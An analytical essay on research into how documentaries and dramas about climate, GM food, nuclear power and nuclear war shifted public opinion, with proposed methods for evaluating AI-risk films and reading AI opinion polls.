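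Films can also change how important a subject seems without changing what people believe about it. In *Beyond behavioral change* (2025), Majestya and Irwanto tested the documentary *Food, Inc.* and the drama *Okja*, both about the food industry, on film students. After both films, the students' judgments of how important the issues were shifted, but their beliefs about the food system and their eating habits did not change significantly.

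### Did Al Gore divide the audience?

Because Gore had been the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, Republicans might have stayed away from his film, or watched it and resisted its message. Big Think made the first point about political films in general, noting that very few Republicans had gone to *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's attack on President Bush. *Inconvenient Truth*, a Big Think post about polling since the film's premiere, concluded that people who were already concerned had become more so, while many others still dismissed the problem.

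National polls are consistent with an early gain followed by a loss. The share of Americans who blamed global warming on human activity rose from 41% to 50% in the months after the film's release, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark*. Gallup (2007) found that the share who worried a great deal rose from 36% to 41% in a year, but it had already risen ten points in the previous two years. Orlando Weekly, citing a Pew survey, reported that the share who called global warming a very serious problem fell from 45% at the start of 2007 to 35% in October 2009. A severe recession began between those dates, so the fall is weak evidence of a reaction against Gore.

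The party divide also predates the film. McCright analysed eight national samples from 2001 to 2008 and found that Democrats and liberals were more concerned about climate change, and held more accurate beliefs about it, than Republicans and conservatives. Democrats who thought they understood the subject well were more concerned than other Democrats, while Republicans who thought they understood it well knew less about it than other Republicans. So an informative film might widen the gap no matter who presents it.

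Researchers tested the messenger's effect more directly in December 2008 with 274 students at two universities in the American Midwest. All heard the same three and a half minutes of narration from Gore's film. Some watched Gore deliver it, others watched an actor introduced as a Harvard climate scientist, and the rest heard an unseen narrator. Gore and the actor did equally well at making students intend to look up, discuss or promote the information. Gore did better than the unseen narrator at making them want to discuss it.

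This is evidence against the idea that Gore was a poor messenger on average, but it doesn't settle whether he divided people. If he had inspired Democrats and annoyed Republicans, the average could have looked the same, and the researchers did not report the two groups separately. The typical student had also been only about 12 when Gore ran for president. The evidence supports the claim that he spoke to an already divided public, but we don't know whether he divided it further. Testing that would require an experiment comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same words from Gore and from a scientist.

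### What carries over to AI

Viewers of AI films, like viewers of these climate films, hear about a danger they can do little to stop on their own. *The AI Doc* drew a small cinema audience, many of whom had probably followed the subject already, so *The Age of Stupid* is a closer match than a Hollywood blockbuster. On this evidence, an evaluator should expect most of any rise in worry or motivation to fade within about three months.

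The German result also suggests that someone who thinks of AI risk as fraud and lost jobs may become less sure that AI is dangerous after watching a film about human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe had the opposite effect, but headlines don't contain scenes that viewers might find far-fetched. Evaluators should ask people how likely they think several specific harms are, because "AI risk" could mean something different to the same person after the film.

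AI films may have more room to change minds than climate films do. Most of Howell's viewers already scored near the top of her scales, and the people who had taken the fewest green actions beforehand said the film led them to take the most new ones. The Harvard talk also seemed to move newcomers most. However, neither study shows that newcomers keep their new views longer.

Using a chatbot every day gives people fresh evidence about AI, whereas driving a car every day teaches them nothing about the climate. If a chatbot helps a viewer at work, the film may soon seem exaggerated to her. If it misleads her or suddenly becomes much more capable, she may remember the film and worry again. A follow-up study should therefore measure how often people use AI and whether they have changed how they use it. It also needs a control group, because AI itself may change a great deal in 15 months.

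Views on AI are also less settled along party lines than views on climate change were in 2006, although Republicans and Democrats have begun to rate OpenAI differently. Because fewer people have taken sides, a well-known partisan might divide an audience on AI more than Gore could on climate change. No study has tested this, so an evaluator should report results for each party both right after the film and at follow-up.

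Most viewers of *Don't Look Up* (2021), a satire in which a comet stands for climate change, saw it at home on Netflix, where *The AI Doc* is now available. Researchers can't survey home viewers at a cinema, so they need to recruit people before a film's release.

Researchers could use Jacobsen's method to study *Artificial*, which opens in a few US cinemas at Christmas, a few weeks before its wider release. They could compare how many people near those cinemas and far from them cancel a ChatGPT subscription or write to Congress about AI. The early cinemas will probably be in large cities, so researchers should first check that the two sets of areas followed similar trends before Christmas. This comparison will no longer work once the film opens everywhere, so researchers will need to question the same people again to find out whether any change lasted.

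## Comparing alarming and reassuring films: genetic engineering and nuclear power

Every climate film in these studies set out to alarm its audience. Some AI films try to reassure viewers instead, such as *The Thinking Game*, which celebrates DeepMind's scientists. Films about genetic engineering and nuclear power are useful for comparing the two approaches because filmmakers have both attacked and defended each technology.

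### What remained after Britain's GM food scare

In spring 1999 the British media suddenly gave far more attention to the risks of genetically modified (GM) food. Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, compared people's attitudes before, during and after this surge. People saw GM food as riskier during the surge and less risky again afterwards. They also came to see fewer benefits in it, and that change appeared to be permanent. Their trust in the regulators didn't change.

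The rise and fall in perceived risk fits the theory of the social amplification of risk, according to which news and public discussion can make a hazard seem larger or smaller even if the hazard itself stays the same. The coverage reached the whole country, so there was no control group, but few other causes would have raised perceived risk and then lowered it on the same timetable. The lasting loss of perceived benefit is harder to attribute to the news. British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand food at about the same time, and shoppers may have doubted the benefits of a product that shops didn't want to sell.

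Whatever the cause, a pollster who asked only about danger would have concluded that the scare had no lasting effect. Evaluators of an AI film should therefore also ask how much good people expect from AI, since viewers may stop worrying within weeks but still expect less from it than they did before.

More coverage doesn't always hurt a technology. Shanahan and Besley (2005) found that Americans' support for agricultural biotechnology was related to how much attention they paid to television news, science programmes and entertainment. Besley said in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Media Changes Perceptions of Genetically Engineered Crops* (2006) that coverage had probably peaked in 2001 and that support then fell as media attention fell. If the coverage had been scaring people, support should have risen instead. But Eyck (2005) found in *The media and public opinion* that newspaper coverage did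 not predict public opinion on biotechnology.

### How audiences responded to reassuring films

*Food Evolution* (2017), narrated by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, defends GM crops with examples such as Hawaii's virus-resistant papaya. In *Evaluating the Impact of the Film "Food Evolution"*, House, Fabian and colleagues (2023) surveyed students, staff and local people before and after a screening at the University of Scranton. Afterwards, people were more likely to think that GM food would increase the world's food supply and less likely to think it would harm health or the environment. They were also more willing to support its use and more likely to say that scientists agree it is safe.

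So a reassuring film can change viewers' answers in the direction its makers want, at least briefly. House and colleagues mention neither a control group nor a later follow-up in their summary. Stated support may also lead to little action, as one of the researchers, Jessica Nolan, had found with *An Inconvenient Truth*.

The other reports on *Food Evolution* come from people who wanted it to succeed. The makers' teaching guide, Food Evolution (2019), claims that the film "has been shifting hearts and minds across the globe". In Science 2.0's *Food Evolution A Tale of Two Cities*, Hank Campbell describes shows of hands before and after two screenings. At the University of Guelph, an agricultural centre in Canada, about 3% of the audience distrusted GM crops beforehand. The film persuaded the people who were unsure, but not the opponents. In New York, about a quarter distrusted the crops beforehand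 and only one person remained unconvinced afterwards.

Field experiments on stories would suggest a result of four people in 100, and the New York result is about six times that. People had to raise their hands in front of their neighbours and the film's producer, director and narrator, so some doubters probably kept their hands down. Campbell also ran a group that defends GM crops and appears in the film. Alison Van Eenennaam, a scientist who appears in it too, gave a less triumphant account on her UC Davis website. She wrote that some people at the screenings she attended changed their minds and others dismissed any facts that didn't fit their views.

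*Pandora's Promise* (2013), directed by Robert Stone, follows five people who used to oppose nuclear power and now support it. The evidence of its effect on audiences is weaker still, consisting of reviews and claims by its supporters. Impact Partners' *Pandora's Promise*, a web page from a company that backed the film, quotes a consultancy's report that it "changed the perceptions of many of its audiences", but gives no figures or method. Breakthrough Institute's *'Pandora's Promise' Wins Nuclear Converts* cites only reviewers, and the institute's president is one of the five people the film follows.

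Support for nuclear power among US voters rose from 33% in 2013 to 44% in 2024, after the film's release, according to the American Nuclear Society's *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change*. This is almost no evidence of the film's effect, because the first figure came two years after the Fukushima accident, when support may have been unusually low, and much else happened in the next 11 years.

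In Scientific American's *Will "Pandora's Promise" Start a New Environmental Movement for Nuclear Power?*, David Ropeik, who writes about risk perception, predicted that the film would persuade some younger and open-minded viewers, but perhaps not older environmentalists for whom opposing nuclear power was part of who they were. He liked how the film counters the dread of an invisible danger by having one of the converts carry a radiation meter around the world. The readings in Paris and on a plane are similar to those at Chernobyl. A researcher could test whether the meter reduces viewers' dread by showing half of them a version without it.

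*Pandora's Promise* is only partly reassuring. *Pro-Nuclear Environmentalism* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2015) points out that the film replaces the image of nuclear fallout with that of catastrophic climate change. Viewers who accept its argument should end up less afraid of reactors and more afraid of coal. A film could similarly calm viewers about AI companies at home by frightening them about companies in China, so an evaluator should ask viewers about both groups of companies.

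*Human Nature* (2019), a film about gene editing, presents both the hope of curing inherited diseases and the fear that parents will design their children. An evaluator studying its effect on viewers would need to ask them about each separately.

### Does bad news count for more than good?

Research on trust gives a reason to expect alarming films to affect people's views more than reassuring ones. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic set out the asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He and his colleagues asked people to rate how much each of 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust. For example, one statement was that the plant kept good records, and another was that it kept poor ones.

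Eiser and White (2006) report a reanalysis of those ratings in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07, so bad news had about one and a half times the effect. Slovic's explanation is that bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often only that nothing went wrong that day.

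Eiser and White suspected that prior opinions were part of the reason, since many people already disliked nuclear power and the bad news also confirmed what they believed. To test this, they described six good and six bad events to people and said that they had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the drug industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for the nuclear industry, but good news did for the drug industry.

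*Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about GM food. People with clear views for or against GM food interpreted events to fit those views. Among people in the middle, bad news had more influence than good news.

Both findings suggest that bad news about AI companies will usually affect people more than good news. A majority of likely US voters already distrust the companies on safety, so bad news about safety will confirm what they think. Half of Americans had not heard of Dario Amodei in April 2026, and if they resemble the undecided people in the British survey, a damaging story about him will affect them more than a flattering one. Only people who already admire the companies should respond more to good news. An evaluator should therefore ask for people's opinions of the companies before showing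 the film, and report results separately for people who distrust the companies, are undecided or admire them.

The kind of news matters too. White and Eiser divided Slovic's statements into single events and lasting policies, then ran a second study to compare them. The table shows how much each kind changed trust in nuclear managers, regardless of whether trust rose or fell.

| News about the plant | Slovic's data (largest possible change: 7) | Second study (largest possible change: 3) |
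| --- | --- | --- |
| Good event | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| Good policy | 3.64 | 1.69 |
| Bad event | 5.10 | 1.55 |
| Bad policy | 4.35 | 1.68 |

In the second study, a good policy raised trust as much as a bad policy lowered it, and the asymmetry appeared only for events. That study was small (its reported statistics suggest about 36 participants), but good policies also raised trust more than good events did in Slovic's data. The good news that raised trust most in his list was that a local board had the power to close the plant.

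This suggests that *The Thinking Game* relies on a weak kind of reassurance, because solving a scientific problem is a single good event. A scene showing that outsiders could stop a company from releasing a model might build more trust. In *The AI Doc*, Sam Altman promises to test each model before release. This is a policy, but viewers have only his word for it, whereas participants in these experiments could take the policies as given.

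All these participants were also predicting how hypothetical news would affect them. Real events have sometimes had less effect than the principle suggests. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed the same people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and again afterwards. Opposition rose only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

Trust can also recover faster than expected. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, used European surveys to follow British confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology. It fell from 40.2% in 1996 to 34.4% in 1999, after a series of alarming stories, then rose to 50.3% in 2002, when coverage had become more positive. Trust ended ten points above where it started, which would be unlikely if it were as hard to rebuild as Slovic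 feared. But three surveys over six years can't show what caused the recovery. James and Marks found that trust depended on how much people knew about science, and suggest that knowledge may soften the effect of bad news.

Only an experiment with films can settle the question for films. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *Food Evolution*, a placebo, or an opposing film, Cui Yongyuan's 2014 documentary, in which the former Chinese state television presenter travels around the United States questioning the safety of GM food. They could do the same with *The Thinking Game* and *Artificial*.

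Showing that both films work would be fairly easy, but showing that one works better would not. Suppose the alarming film lowers trust by 0.3 standard deviations and the reassuring one raises it by 0.2, roughly the ratio in Slovic's data. About 390 people in each group would be enough to detect the smaller effect. To compare the sizes of the two effects, researchers must measure both against the same placebo group, so chance variation in that group counts twice:

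people in each of the three groups = 6 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 4,700

Asking about trust beforehand could again nearly halve the number of participants needed. A smaller study might find a clear effect for the alarming film and an uncertain one for the reassuring film. That difference could easily be chance, so it wouldn't be good evidence that alarm works better.

### Bad news about the critics

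Both reassuring films also attack the technology's opponents. Scientific American's *When GMOs Are the Movie Star* describes a scene in *Food Evolution* in which Charles Benbrook, an economist whose papers GM opponents often cite, "glances furtively around a crowded lobby". *Pandora's Promise* shows the campaigner Helen Caldicott, who scolds climate deniers for ignoring science, failing to reconcile that with her claim that Chernobyl may kill more than a million people.

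If bad news has more effect than good, these scenes may help the industry more than praise would. A viewer's opinion of Monsanto could stay as low as before while their opinion of its critics drops sharply. Evaluators should therefore also ask viewers how much they trust the critics.

Reassuring facts have an effect even when no attack accompanies them. McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, found that teaching people about GM food made their attitudes toward it more positive. *Food Evolution* also had the advantage that scientists broadly agree that GM food is safe. A film reassuring people about human extinction from AI could not honestly claim such agreement, because AI researchers are divided about the risk.

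### Who paid, and whether viewers should be told

The Institute of Food Technologists, a scientific society, paid for *Food Evolution*. According to Farm Progress (2017), the organic food industry called the film corporate propaganda because some of the society's staff had ties to DuPont and Monsanto. In *The Genesis of Food Evolution* (2017), the filmmakers say they got all their money from the society and had the final say over the film. ISAAA's *'Food Evolution' Movie Redefines GM Food Debate* adds that the society approached the filmmakers, then hesitated over their plan to focus on GM crops.

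That hesitation is some evidence that the society didn't order a film in favour of GM crops. But although final cut stops a sponsor from changing a film, the sponsor can still choose filmmakers who are likely to agree with it.

The dispute over *Pandora's Promise* was more about who got to speak. Atomic Insights' *Pandora's Promise Review Roundup* quotes a *New York Times* critic who complained that the film features only like-minded advocates. Stone told the magazine Policy Options that his converts knew the case against nuclear power because they used to make it, and that the film spends its first 20 minutes on that case. He denied that it was industry propaganda. Although the converts can explain their old objections, they can't show how a well-informed opponent would answer them now. *The Thinking Game* has a related problem because DeepMind both gave the director access and released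 the film.

Telling people who funded a study can change how they judge its evidence. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 US doctors summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying each trial's quality and stated funder. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when told that industry had funded the trial, even if the trial was rigorous. The result suggests that disclosing a funder can make people discount good evidence as well as bad, though cinema audiences may react differently from doctors, who are used to weighing research.

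Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same film and adding an opening caption about its funding for a random half. If the film moves opinion by 5 points and the caption removes half of that, they would need about 2,260 people for each version, four times as many as they would need to detect the film's own effect. They would also have to word the caption carefully. "Paid for by a scientific society" and "paid for by a society whose staff have ties to Monsanto" would both be fair descriptions of *Food Evolution*, but the first might make viewers trust it more.

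## Separating a film's effect from the publicity around it: films about nuclear war and accidents

The US television network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The drama follows a doctor, a farming family and their neighbours in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. Between 80 and 100 million people watched it.

The promoters of *The AI Doc* treat the 1983 broadcast of *The Day After* as a model. In a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris said their film "is really inspired by the history" of the earlier one. On the Center for Humane Technology's own podcast, he said that *The Day After* had "crystallized a mass movement against nuclear weapons", partly through its effect on President Reagan. The dates don't fit that claim well. Overpeck notes in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (2012) that hundreds of thousands of people had marched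 against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, and that polls that year found as many as eight in ten people in favour of a freeze on nuclear arms.

Hernandez, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an advocacy group, also credits the film with inspiring "a president and the public" to work for a world without nuclear weapons. The claim about the public can be checked against dozens of studies. The main difficulty for researchers was that the film came with enormous publicity, which may also have affected people who never watched it.

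### A month when nobody could avoid the subject

Anti-nuclear groups obtained advance copies of the film and started organising around it in late summer, arranging viewing parties and handing out discussion guides. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes around the day of the broadcast. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," one campaigner told the *New York Times*. Conservatives added to the publicity by attacking the film before they had seen it, and psychiatrists warned people not to watch it alone.

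Another campaign ran at the same time. On 30 October, the astronomer Carl Sagan announced the theory of nuclear winter in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes how Sagan's team had hired a public relations firm to spread the news that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet. Someone who missed the film could easily have read about nuclear winter instead.

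### What the audience studies found

For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents had nuclear war more on their minds, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive it. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a war, yet more likely to intend to take part in anti-nuclear activities. The increase in intended activism was strongest among viewers, but many of the other changes appeared across the whole sample. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the controversy around the film had contributed to its impact.

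The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also questioned a panel of people before and after the film. They found that people spent more time thinking about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. How much the issue was on people's minds and how much they knew about it changed more than their attitudes did. Another team, led by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, concluded that the issue was on people's minds more because of the media attention as a whole, not the film itself.

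For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* aired, some before the broadcast and others after it. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not shift. Unexpectedly, support for Reagan rose, although the film's director had wanted to discredit his arms policies. The researchers call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people support their leader when they feel threatened.

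An interview ABC held straight after the film may also explain the gain. In it, Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, told viewers that preventing such a war was already the government's policy. People polled by telephone late that evening may have been reacting to him. An evaluator of an AI film should therefore ask viewers what they think of the president and the AI companies, even if the film takes no position on either, and record what they watched next.

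Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, tested 63 undergraduates before and after they watched the film and gave questionnaires to 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggests that the publicity made non-viewers imagine nuclear war, and that what they imagined was milder than what the film showed. Most other studies did not find this pattern, so it could be peculiar to these students.

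The film upset people. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, measured the mood of 37 volunteers. Their average score on a standard anxiety scale, which runs from 20 to 80, rose from 41 just before the film to 55 just after. Among the 19 who replied again 72 hours later, the average was back to its starting level. The 18 who didn't reply may have felt worse, and one man dropped out after writing "drained" on his questionnaire.

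Daniel and colleagues compared these scores with results from earlier films. A film about accidents in a woodworking shop had raised men's anxiety by 14 points, while *The Day After* raised it by 11. Viewers' distress is therefore a poor guide to how important they think a danger is.

### Thinking about it more, without changing sides

Fiske (1986) reviewed this research in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. The clearest effect was that nuclear war became more salient to viewers and non-viewers alike, though this faded after several weeks. People also came to expect fewer survivors, less food and worse medical care after a nuclear war.

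Harris made a similar point about images when he told Sam Harris, the podcast's host, that everyone in 1983 knew what an atomic bomb looked like but hadn't faced what a war would do. Fiske's evidence supports him. People in earlier surveys mostly described nuclear war in the abstract, as total ruin, and mentioned damaged buildings more than suffering people.

Fiske lists 14 reports on the film by 13 research teams, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, and none found that it changed people's preferences on nuclear policy. New Lines Magazine's *Nuclear War Movies Are Back* reports that some viewers became "instant pacifists", but Fiske used that phrase for what observers had expected, and concluded that few viewers, if any, became pacifists.

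Few people acted, either. ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers, and the callers mostly supported the film. The White House needed a day to count its calls, but Fiske found no flood of protest there or in Congress. People did contact anti-nuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. Hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

Fiske's comparison of activists with other people suggests why more didn't follow. Activists thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens could prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak's evidence suggests that the film and its publicity encouraged people to think about nuclear war but weakened their belief that citizens could prevent it.

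In a 1986 study that Powell describes, Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman analysed surveys of US high-school seniors and found that frequent worry about nuclear war was unrelated to despair, the belief that annihilation was likely and humanity would not survive. Worriers tended to take an interest in politics, while those who despaired tended to avoid it. Evaluators of a film about human extinction from AI need to ask about both worry and despair, because a film that causes despair could seem successful if they measured only worry.

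### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the questions. Schofield and Pavelchak point out that many opinion polls covered government policy, whereas their own questions also covered feelings, survival and people's power to act. The policy questions left little room for change, since 77% of Americans already supported a freeze if the Soviet Union joined it. The film also offered viewers no policy to support. Its makers presented it as apolitical and cut a reference to the American missiles then going into Western Europe. *The AI Doc*, by contrast, ends by asking viewers to press for an agreement, so the lack of a policy effect in 1983 is weaker evidence about its influence.

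The studies also measured change over different periods.

| Study | First questions | Later questions | What could have caused a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schofield and Pavelchak | Two weeks before | After the broadcast | The last two weeks of publicity, the film, discussion afterwards and other news |
| Crossen and colleagues | Earlier that evening | Later that evening | The film, and perhaps the start of ABC's discussion |
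| Daniel and colleagues | Just before watching | Just after, then 72 hours later | The film at first, then also three days of news and discussion |

The publicity had been running for weeks by the evening of 20 November. If it had already changed people's minds, Crossen and colleagues' first sample would have included that change, and the film could have seemed to have no effect. Even Schofield and Pavelchak began a week after Sagan's article and months after the activists had started work. Both studies could therefore have missed much of the publicity's effect.

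A third reason may explain a direct contradiction. Fiske reports that the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was, or on their sense of political power, and cites early reports by Schofield and Pavelchak among others. Schofield and Pavelchak's own 1989 article reports that both changed. Both findings could be accurate if viewers and non-viewers changed by similar amounts, because comparing the two groups would then show no effect of the film, while comparing November with December would show a large change.

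### How exposed non-viewers distort the comparison

Suppose researchers ask people whether they think about nuclear war at least once a week, and half of them then watch the film. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewers | 30% | 48% | +18 points |
| Non-viewers | 20% | 32% | +12 points |
| Everyone | 25% | 40% | +15 points |

Using the non-viewers as a control group attributes 18 − 12 = 6 points to the film. This assumes the film did not affect the non-viewers, but some of them read about it in a magazine, argued about it at work or saw a politician denounce it on television, none of which would have happened without the film.

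If the publicity caused the entire 12-point rise among non-viewers, the film and its publicity together raised the share by 18 points among viewers, three times the 6 points found by subtraction, and by 15 points in the whole population.

If unrelated news caused the 12 points, however, the film's total effect on viewers was 6 points. Only half of the people watched, so the average effect across everyone would be 3 points. There was plenty of such news. For example, on 23 November, three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva, which gave anyone surveyed afterwards a new reason to think about nuclear war.

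So the total effect on the whole population lies between 3 and 15 points, assuming the publicity and the other news both pushed the figure up. A larger sample would not narrow that range, because everyone in it would have lived through the same month. The before-and-after figure for everyone combines the effects of the film, the publicity and the Geneva walkout, and the table has no data that would separate them.

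Even the 6 points may not be due to the film alone. People who watched it probably also read more about it than non-viewers did. One experiment that Fiske cites suggests that viewers found the film more upsetting because they had heard it would be. If so, the same film would have had a smaller effect without the warnings, so researchers can't simply add the film's effect to the publicity's.

If the publicity pushes non-viewers in the opposite direction, as it may have done in Steyaert's study, the comparison misleads in another way. Suppose acceptance of nuclear war stays at 20% among viewers and rises from 20% to 26% among non-viewers. Subtracting one change from the other makes it look as if the film reduced acceptance by 6 percentage points. The film may have protected its viewers from the effect of the publicity, but neither group became more opposed to nuclear war, and the population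 as a whole became more accepting of it.

In a study published in 1972, Donald Granberg and Norman Faye tested *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary about the two bombings that had less publicity around it than *The Day After*. Fiske reports that, much like the later film, it made people more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war but left their policy preferences unchanged. This suggests that the images themselves caused some of the reaction to *The Day After* in 1983, though it doesn't show how much.

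### Separating the two for the next film

The cheapest improvement is to add a third survey. An evaluator would question the same people before the publicity starts, the day before the release, and a few weeks after it. Any change between the first two surveys can't be due to watching the film, so it gives a rough upper limit on the effect of the early publicity, though it also includes the effect of other news. It is too late to survey people before the publicity for *Artificial* starts, because the trailers and the dispute over Amazon have already been widely covered. Surveys now, on 24 December and in late January would still separate the effect of the remaining advance publicity from changes after the opening.

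Comparing countries could help separate a film's effect from that of other AI news. If a film opens in the United States months before it opens in Britain, people in both countries will hear about the same new AI models, but Britons will hear less about the film. The evaluator would have to check that opinion in the two countries had been moving in parallel before the American release.

Only an experiment can show how publicity changes the experience of watching a film. Researchers could randomly assign people to read articles about the film or about something else, and then randomly show them the film or a placebo. Comparing the four groups would show the film's effect with and without publicity, and the effect of publicity alone. The experiment would work best before the film is famous and, like the four-group test of builders' warnings, would need a large sample.

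Publicity is a smaller problem for *The AI Doc*. Few Americans saw it in a cinema, and most of the others had probably never heard of it. People who follow AI closely are the exception, because they may have heard Harris make his case on a podcast without seeing the film. Evaluators should ask every non-viewer what they have heard about the film and from whom.

### *The China Syndrome*, *Chernobyl* and *Oppenheimer*

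*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant, opened in March 1979, 12 days before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The film gave an ABC executive the idea for *The Day After*. No study appears to have measured the effect of *The China Syndrome* on audiences. A good one would have had to survey people before and after they saw the film, all within those 12 days. After that, nearly everyone had heard about the real meltdown, and researchers could not have reliably separated the film's effect from that of the news.

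HBO's drama series *Chernobyl* (2019), about the 1986 disaster, is better known, but its effect has hardly been measured any better. Wellerstein (2019), a historian of nuclear weapons, asked friends and colleagues what had interested them about it, and acknowledges that this was unsystematic. The Moscow Times' *Russians Fear Chernobyl Repeat Hits Record Low, Poll Says* covers a 2019 survey of 1,608 Russians. Only 30% thought a second Chernobyl could happen in the coming years, down from 69% in 2000. A sociologist at Levada, the polling organisation, attributes the fall to the passing of the generation that remembers the accident. The two figures are 19 years apart, so they can't show whether the series frightened anyone.

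American surveys don't establish whether the series changed opinion either. Bisconti Research's *May 2021 National Public Opinion Survey* (2021) found that the share of people who gave US nuclear plants high safety ratings rose from 47% in 2020 to 57% in 2021. This is evidence against a large and lasting scare, but both figures were collected after the series, so ratings could still have dropped in 2019. Bisconti's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2025) speculates that dramatisation of the accident "may have influenced perceptions" of safety.

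Researchers tried to measure the effect of Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* (2023) by surveying nationally representative samples of Italians before and after its release. Younger people, men and people with more education were more likely to have seen the film, so the researchers corrected for this in several ways, such as pairing viewers with non-viewers who were about as likely to see it. They found some evidence that the film increased support for negotiations on nuclear arms control, but not with every method. It did not change views on giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, on their spread to other countries or on their use.

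*The Oppenheimer Opportunity*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that six in ten Americans were interested in learning more about US nuclear weapons policy. Without an earlier survey for comparison, nobody can tell whether the film *Oppenheimer* affected that interest.

The Italian corrections deal with self-selection, but they don't remove the effect of publicity on non-viewers and may make that problem worse. A young graduate who didn't see *Oppenheimer* is a good match for one who did, but he is also among the people most likely to have read about the film and heard friends discuss it. If that changed his views too, the comparison understates the combined effect of the film and its publicity. Evaluators who match viewers of an AI film with similar non-viewers should report the result twice, once for all pairs and once for pairs in which the non-viewer had heard little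 about the film. If the second estimate is much larger, publicity may be the reason, although people who have heard little about a famous film probably differ from its viewers in other ways.

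## Reading national polls around AI media events

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September, a few days after *The AI Doc* reached Netflix. Someone promoting the film could easily claim that it caused the rise in concern.

To support that claim, an evaluator would need a poll question asked in the same words before and after the release. The share of people giving the relevant answer shouldn't already have been rising, and nothing else in those weeks should explain the change. The change also has to be larger than chance would produce between two samples. Few claims about AI and public opinion pass all four checks.

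### What Americans think now

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Neither party has gained much from this, with 23% trusting the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

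Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. But more respondents worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

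Concern about extinction doesn't make AI a leading political issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can give very inaccurate results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

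Views are more favourable in much of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

### How a change of wording can look like a change of mind

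Three polls seem to show support for AI regulation rising as *The AI Doc* went from cinemas to Netflix. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), based on a survey that finished a week before the film opened, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Just after the opening, 75% told YouGov (2026) that AI should be more regulated. Quinnipiac's figure in September was 86%.

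But the three pollsters asked different questions. Annenberg let people say that the government had done "about the right amount", and 26% did. YouGov's nearest option was no change in regulation, which only 9% chose. Quinnipiac asked about one specific rule. In March, days before the film opened, Quinnipiac University (2026) had asked a yes-or-no question about whether the government was doing enough, and 74% said it wasn't. So the gap between 65% and 75% predates the film's release.

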